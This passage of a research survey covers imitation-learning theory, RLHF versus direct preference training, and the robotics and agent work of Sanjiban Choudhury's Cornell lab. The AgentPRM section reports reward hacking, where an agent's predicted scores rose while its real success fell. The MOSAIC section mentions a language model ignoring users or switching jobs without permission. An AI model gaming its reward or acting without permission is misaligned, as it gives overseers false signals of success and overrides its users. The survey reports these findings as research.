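For example, with a million possible policies, 10,000 drives, a maximum reward of 100 and 95% confidence, the loss is at most about 1.4. The bound depends on the number of steps only if the maximum reward grows with it, and then the bound grows linearly. Foster and colleagues also proved that under these conditions no interactive method can do better in general. In their experiments with a walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make cloning worse.

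This is consistent with the older quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per decision as given. The newer result is about how many recorded drives the learner needs, and longer drives give the same policy more examples to learn from.

If the expert acts partly at random, however, the number of drives needed can grow quadratically with their length, even for interactive methods. Interaction can still help when the learner uses a separate policy for each step. Foster and colleagues left to others a thorough study of learners that cannot represent their expert. Their main result therefore applies to what Choudhury and his co-authors had called the easy regime, for which Choudhury's group had also recommended cloning.

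*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case, though it does not cite Foster and colleagues. A car may not be able to read a police officer's hand signals, and a humanoid robot may not be able to jump as high as the person it is imitating. More data will not fix either problem. The learner will inevitably make some mistakes, and it has to practise to find out which ones are serious.

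This also changes which states the robot should start practising from. For example, starting it in mid-air next to a basketball hoop is useless if it can never jump that high, and it would do better to learn a layup. The team's algorithm, GUITAR, adds starting states that the learner can reach, such as those in imperfect recordings from a robot of the same build.

When GUITAR starts from the expert's states, its bound has three parts:

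*T* · (limits of the learner) + *T*² · (error in improving the policy) + *T* · (error in choosing the reward)

More practice can reduce the second part and more rounds of training can reduce the third, but the first is permanent. The first part grows linearly with the length of the task only if the learner can always find an action nearly as good as the best one available, whatever the reward. If the gap between those two actions grows with the length of the task, the total can become quadratic again. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues noted that their condition does not capture whether a policy can recover from its mistakes, so it offers little insight into problems like the cliff. They showed that without some condition of this kind, no method can guarantee success with a reasonable amount of practice.

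In one test, a four-legged robot had to get through a maze with a barrier blocking the expert's route. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze, but its starting states came from the best policy the robot could carry out, which a real project would not have. The team separately tested GUITAR with worse data.

Cloning is therefore a sensible first choice when the learner has the same information and abilities as its expert, but robots that learn from people often have neither.

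### Why reinforcement learning helps language models

The usual argument for practice, that it teaches a learner to recover from mistakes, is weaker for language models because they normally cannot delete a bad word once they have written it. Yet developers get better results from the two-stage method of RLHF than from training the language model directly on the same preferences. This is puzzling because the reward model from the first stage contains no information beyond those preferences.

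In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues first proved that the two approaches should give the same result under ideal conditions, including perfect training and a reward model that can represent exactly the same preferences as the language model.

They then compared the approaches on summarizing online posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Both used direct preference optimization (DPO), a training algorithm that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The direct version used only the human preferences. In the two-stage version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The two-stage version won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly the same when they used less preference data.

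They considered six explanations. One was that the extra examples make training easier without adding information, but nearly tripling the number of posts barely improved the results. Another was that reward models benefit more from varied data, but the two-stage method still helped when all the data came from a single model.

The best-supported explanation was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, just as checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving it. A reward model can therefore learn to judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that do well under a fairly simple reward, instead of every possible policy. The 2023 paper had given much the same reason for inferring a reward from an expert's actions instead of copying them.

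If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The team tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** These are so short that writing one is hardly more complicated than judging it. The two-stage method improved the win rate by only about one percentage point.
- **Scoring by word overlap.** Here the score depended on how many words a summary shared, in order, with one written by a person. To judge this well, a reward model would have to know the person's summary, and then it could simply copy it. The two-stage method gave no improvement.

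These are good tests because either result could have contradicted the explanation. But they are only two variations on one task, and the two-word test used GPT-4o's preferences instead of human ones. If the explanation is right, the gap should also close with enough preference data, but the dataset was too small to show this. Swamy and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to help even more on tasks that need longer planning, including those done by language-model agents.

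## The PoRTaL lab at Cornell

Much of the research in PoRTaL, Choudhury's lab at Cornell, is about how robots can learn from people whose bodies and information differ from the robots'. On his homepage, Choudhury describes the lab's aim as "everyday robots for everyday users". He also trains language-model agents, which take a series of actions, such as web or software commands, to finish a task.

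A photo caption in New India Abroad's *Sanjiban Choudhury bags Navy Young Investigator Award* names five doctoral students. The article covered a 2024 award, so the lab's membership may have changed since.

- **Kushal Kedia** works on robots that learn from videos of people and predict how people will move.
- **Yuki Wang**, who publishes as Huaxiaoyue Wang, uses language models to plan household tasks and work out what a user wants.
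- **Gonzalo Gonzalez-Pumariega** studies how well language models plan. Choudhury's homepage credits Gonzalez-Pumariega with a planning benchmark, which is probably *Robotouille* (2025), a test of asynchronous planning, where one job can run while the agent starts another.
- **Yunhai Feng and Yujin Kim** are not among the authors of the three robotics projects described below, and their research topics are unconfirmed.

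Undergraduates and master's students also do research in the lab. Prithwish Dan, the master's student in the photograph, was co-first author with Kedia on one of the lab's best-known papers.

### Funding

| Award | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Google research award, May 2024 | Unknown | Training language models to make decisions as a conventional planner would |
| US Navy Young Investigator award, July 2024 | $750,000 over three years | Teaching robots complex tasks with many steps |
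| OpenAI Superalignment award, August 2024 | Unknown | Getting agents trained on easy tasks to do hard ones |
| National Science Foundation CAREER award, announced January 2026 | $615,790 (estimated total) | Robots that learn by watching, interacting and collaborating |

The first three dates are when Choudhury made his announcements. The Navy chose 24 researchers from more than 230 applicants that year. Its example of a complex task is repairing a ship's engine, which a robot would learn to do from manuals, instructional videos and feedback it receives while working. According to New India Abroad, the money pays for two graduate students and new robots, and the lab will release its results as open source.

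News reports give a lower figure for the CAREER award than the National Science Foundation's award record does. Ramesh, writing for the American Bazaar, put it at $400,000, citing a Cornell press release, but New India Abroad explained that this is the minimum the programme pays over five years. The foundation's record lists the project as running from August 2025 to July 2030. Choudhury plans to test robots in homes and greenhouses, on jobs that include cooking, organizing clutter and managing crops. All three parts of the project continue research that the lab had already started.

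### Following one human video

A robot may have to copy a task from a video of a person, such as moving a kettle and switching on a light. A policy could learn to translate such videos into robot actions from paired recordings of a person and a robot doing the same long task, but collecting enough pairs is impractical.

XSkill, an earlier method, does not use them. It trains a network to turn each video frame into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that should be similar whether a person or a robot is doing the task. The policy is trained only to follow robot videos, but then has to follow a human video. This can fail if the person moves faster than the robot or uses both hands.

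In *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution*, Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2024) train the policy on clips of people as well. Their method, RHyME, starts with recordings of a robot doing long tasks and a separate collection of short human clips. Nobody has to label which clip matches which part of a robot recording.

1. Train a network to produce embeddings for both kinds of video.
2. Cut each robot recording into short segments.
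3. For each segment, find the human clip that is most similar as a whole.
4. Join these clips to make an imagined human video of the full task.
5. Train the policy to produce the robot's recorded actions, sometimes from the imagined human video and sometimes from the real robot video.
6. Show the finished policy a new human video and let it act.

The comparison in the third step uses *optimal transport*, which measures how much it costs to turn one sequence into another. Every robot frame has an equal amount of weight, and the calculation spreads that weight evenly over the human frames in the cheapest way:

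distance = min over *M* of Σ *C*(*i*, *j*) · *M*(*i*, *j*)

Here *C*(*i*, *j*) is the difference between robot frame *i* and human frame *j*, and *M*(*i*, *j*) is the weight moved between them.

This helps when the person moves the kettle with one hand and switches on the light with the other. No robot frame shows both actions, so matching individual frames can confuse the kettle with the light, but the correct match is still the closest over the whole clip. Optimal transport beat a frame-matching version of RHyME on all three simulated datasets.

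The simulated demonstrators were not people. In the easiest dataset, a sphere replaced the robot in the video. In the hardest, the demonstrator did two tasks at once, and the robot completed 53% of the demonstrated tasks with RHyME and 1% with XSkill.

The team tested RHyME on a real robot arm with four kitchen tasks. They trained it on 40 robot recordings, each a sequence of three tasks, and about 15 minutes of human video. On combinations of tasks seen in training, RHyME was only slightly better than XSkill. On new combinations, it completed 67% of tasks, compared with 33% for XSkill.

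If each of the ten videos of new combinations showed three tasks, the percentages correspond to 20 and 10 completed tasks out of 30. Most of that gap came from the light switch, which XSkill never tried to use and RHyME used successfully nine times out of ten. This is good evidence that RHyME can fix a bad mismatch, but weaker evidence of a general improvement.

In *Robot see, robot do*, Cornell's announcement of the method, DiPietro (2025) reported that it needs "just 30 minutes of robot data" and raises task success by more than 50%. The 30-minute figure is not in the paper, but it is plausible, since it would mean 45 seconds for each of the 40 recordings. The 50% figure is in the paper and probably refers to the 52-point gap in the hardest simulation. The real robot's success rate doubled, a gain of 34 points.

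RHyME searches its bank of videos during training, whereas DiPietro described the robot doing so after watching a new video. The robot also can't learn an entirely new skill from one video. Each task must already appear in both the robot recordings and the human clips, and the robot needs examples of moving from one task to the next. It learns from the new video which familiar tasks to do and in what order.

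Other researchers have continued to work on the problem. *HOST* (2026) first works out how far the robot has progressed through the human video, then predicts what the robot should see next and derives its actions from that prediction.

### Cooking and putting away groceries

*MOSAIC* (Wang, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which two robots, one on wheels and one fixed to a table, cook with a person. A language model assigns jobs, another program predicts the person's movements, and separate skills handle actions such as picking up and stirring. In 60 trials with six recipes, the system completed 41 without an error. It completed 91.6% of individual subtasks, but at that rate a recipe with five subtasks would go perfectly only about 64% of the time. The four users were co-authors of the paper, so strangers might have had more trouble.

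The separate parts made it easier to trace failures, which included misheard speech, wrongly identified objects and people stepping out of the camera's view. The team could also test each part separately. When a robot stirred a pot while a person added vegetables, it hit the person's hand in two of ten trials if it assumed the hand would stay still, and in none if it used predictions of the hand's movement. Breaking the language model's decisions into smaller ones also made it less likely to ignore users or change jobs without permission, although the paper gives two figures for the reduction, 62.8% and 47.8%.

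*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) is about a robot that puts groceries in a fridge the way its user prefers. Two demonstrations may not show whether the user wants fruit on the top shelf or just wants it kept together, so a language model proposes several preferences that fit the demonstrations, and a plan for each. If one plan is good enough under all the likely preferences, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the language model writes some yes-or-no questions, and the system asks the user the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. For example, if four preferences are equally likely, a question that splits them two and two is better than one that singles out one of them.

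In 100 simulated cases, with a language model playing the user, APRICOT found a suitable preference 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. A method that asked no questions did so 35% of the time, and letting a language model run the questioning gave 39% or 43%, depending on the set-up. On the hardest scenarios with a real robot, 89% of placements satisfied the preference APRICOT had inferred, so this figure measures its planning rather than whether it understood the user. The method assumes that one of the proposed preferences is right.

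### A teacher that must not give away the answer

In *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), Choudhury and Paloma Sodhi of ASAPP Research trained language-model agents with a privileged teacher, which Choudhury had earlier used for path search. Their method, LEAP, is a form of DAgger that starts with a student model trained on demonstrations. In each round, a teacher model corrects the student's failed attempts using information the student cannot see, such as where an object is. The teacher has to suggest better reasoning and a better action at each step without revealing this information.

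In one case, a student looking for a phone opened drawers one by one. The teacher had been given the phone's location, desk 1. If the teacher had sent the student straight there, the student would have learned to guess locations without the information needed to find them. Instead, the teacher explained that phones are often on desks, so desks are a better place to start. This avoids the earlier problem of the robot in the dark room, whose teacher never showed it how to look for the door.

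Choudhury and Sodhi proved that, after *N* rounds, at least one version of the student satisfies

student's average reward ≥ teacher's average reward − *H* · (*ε* + *γ*)

*H* again reflects how hard it is to recover from a mistake, and *γ* is a training error that shrinks with more rounds. *ε* is the average difference between the teacher's actions and those of the best policy without the hidden information. Hidden information can improve the teacher's reward, but *ε* increases if the teacher relies on it too openly.

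They tested this trade-off with five versions of the teacher's instructions on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The student's success rate started at 65.7%. It rose to 73.1% with a teacher that made almost no use of the hidden information, and to 91% with one that used it carefully. A teacher that used it freely gave corrections the student could not act on, and the success rate fell to 5.2%.

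The main results, from 2024, used GPT-4o as the teacher. The ALFWorld and InterCode scores are percentages of tasks completed, and the WebShop score measures how well a purchase matches a request.

| Test | Student | Before LEAP | Best after LEAP | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 65.7 | 91.8 | 65.7 |
| WebShop, online shopping | Llama 3, 8 billion | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
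| InterCode Bash, file commands | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 41.4 | 49.9 | 71.3 |
| InterCode Bash, file commands | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 60.3 | 71.8 | 71.3 |

The paper's title is true in a limited sense. GPT-4o's scores come from runs without the hidden information, and it had no training on these tests. On ALFWorld, the student did better mainly because it learned where objects tend to be in that game, while GPT-4o relied on general knowledge. On InterCode, the smaller student scored well below GPT-4o, and the larger one effectively tied with it.

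The Llama model also reached 91.8% on ALFWorld when it acted as its own teacher with access to the hidden information. Choudhury and Sodhi concluded that this information, rather than the teacher's ability, accounted for most of the result there, but warned that other tasks might need a more capable teacher. The method was slow because every round required complete new attempts at the tasks.

### Scoring each step

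LEAP needs someone to supply the hidden information. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) dropped that requirement and trained agents with reinforcement learning. An agent may take 30 actions before it finds out whether it has succeeded, so it is hard to tell which actions helped. A *process reward model* scores each action by how well the task is likely to go afterwards.

In his method, AgentPRM, the agent first attempts the same tasks many times. If it opened the fridge at a certain point in eight attempts and succeeded in six of those, that action gets a score of about 0.75. A second model learns to predict these scores, including for actions the agent has not tried. The agent then trains to choose actions with high predicted scores while staying close to its previous version, and the cycle repeats.

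A Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved from 64.9% to 88.1% on ALFWorld in three rounds. It reached 91.0% when it generated 16 possible actions at each turn and took the highest-scoring one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76.1% with the same instructions but no training on the game.

The agent could also learn to exploit the scoring model. In one run, its predicted scores kept rising while its actual success rate fell from 82% to 70%. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy gets a high score without doing the task well. Retraining the scoring model on new attempts helped, but Choudhury found no reliable way to detect the problem without measuring actual success. He trained several scoring models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree, but all their scores rose together.

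Choudhury also proposed InversePRM, which learns the scores from demonstrations and needs no record of which attempts succeeded. The scoring model learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's, much as in inverse reinforcement learning. InversePRM came close to the expert's performance after one round and needed fewer attempts than AgentPRM.

### Choudhury on alignment and home robots

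On his homepage, Choudhury describes his subject as agents that "self-align through few-shot interactions with humans and their environment". In the lab's research, this means using a few demonstrations, answers or corrections to work out what someone wants. APRICOT, for example, does this by asking questions about the fridge.

He calls the plan funded by OpenAI "task super alignment" and describes its goal as "generalization from easy to hard tasks". Such generalization would be useful where people can demonstrate or check the easy tasks but not the hard ones. The RHyME, MOSAIC and APRICOT papers acknowledge the OpenAI grant, but none trains a system on easy tasks and tests it on harder ones.

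Choudhury has criticized the usual way of training robots. He told DiPietro that it takes thousands of hours of controlling them remotely, which he called "just impossible." When he won the Navy award, he told New India Abroad that he looked forward to giving a system "a completely new task" and seeing what it could do. That goal is much more ambitious than RHyME, which can only recombine tasks it has already learned.

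DiPietro also wrote that home robot assistants are "still a long way off". The Robot Report's *Cornell University teaches robots new tasks from how-to videos* (2025) attributed this view to the Cornell team, but neither article quotes Choudhury saying it.
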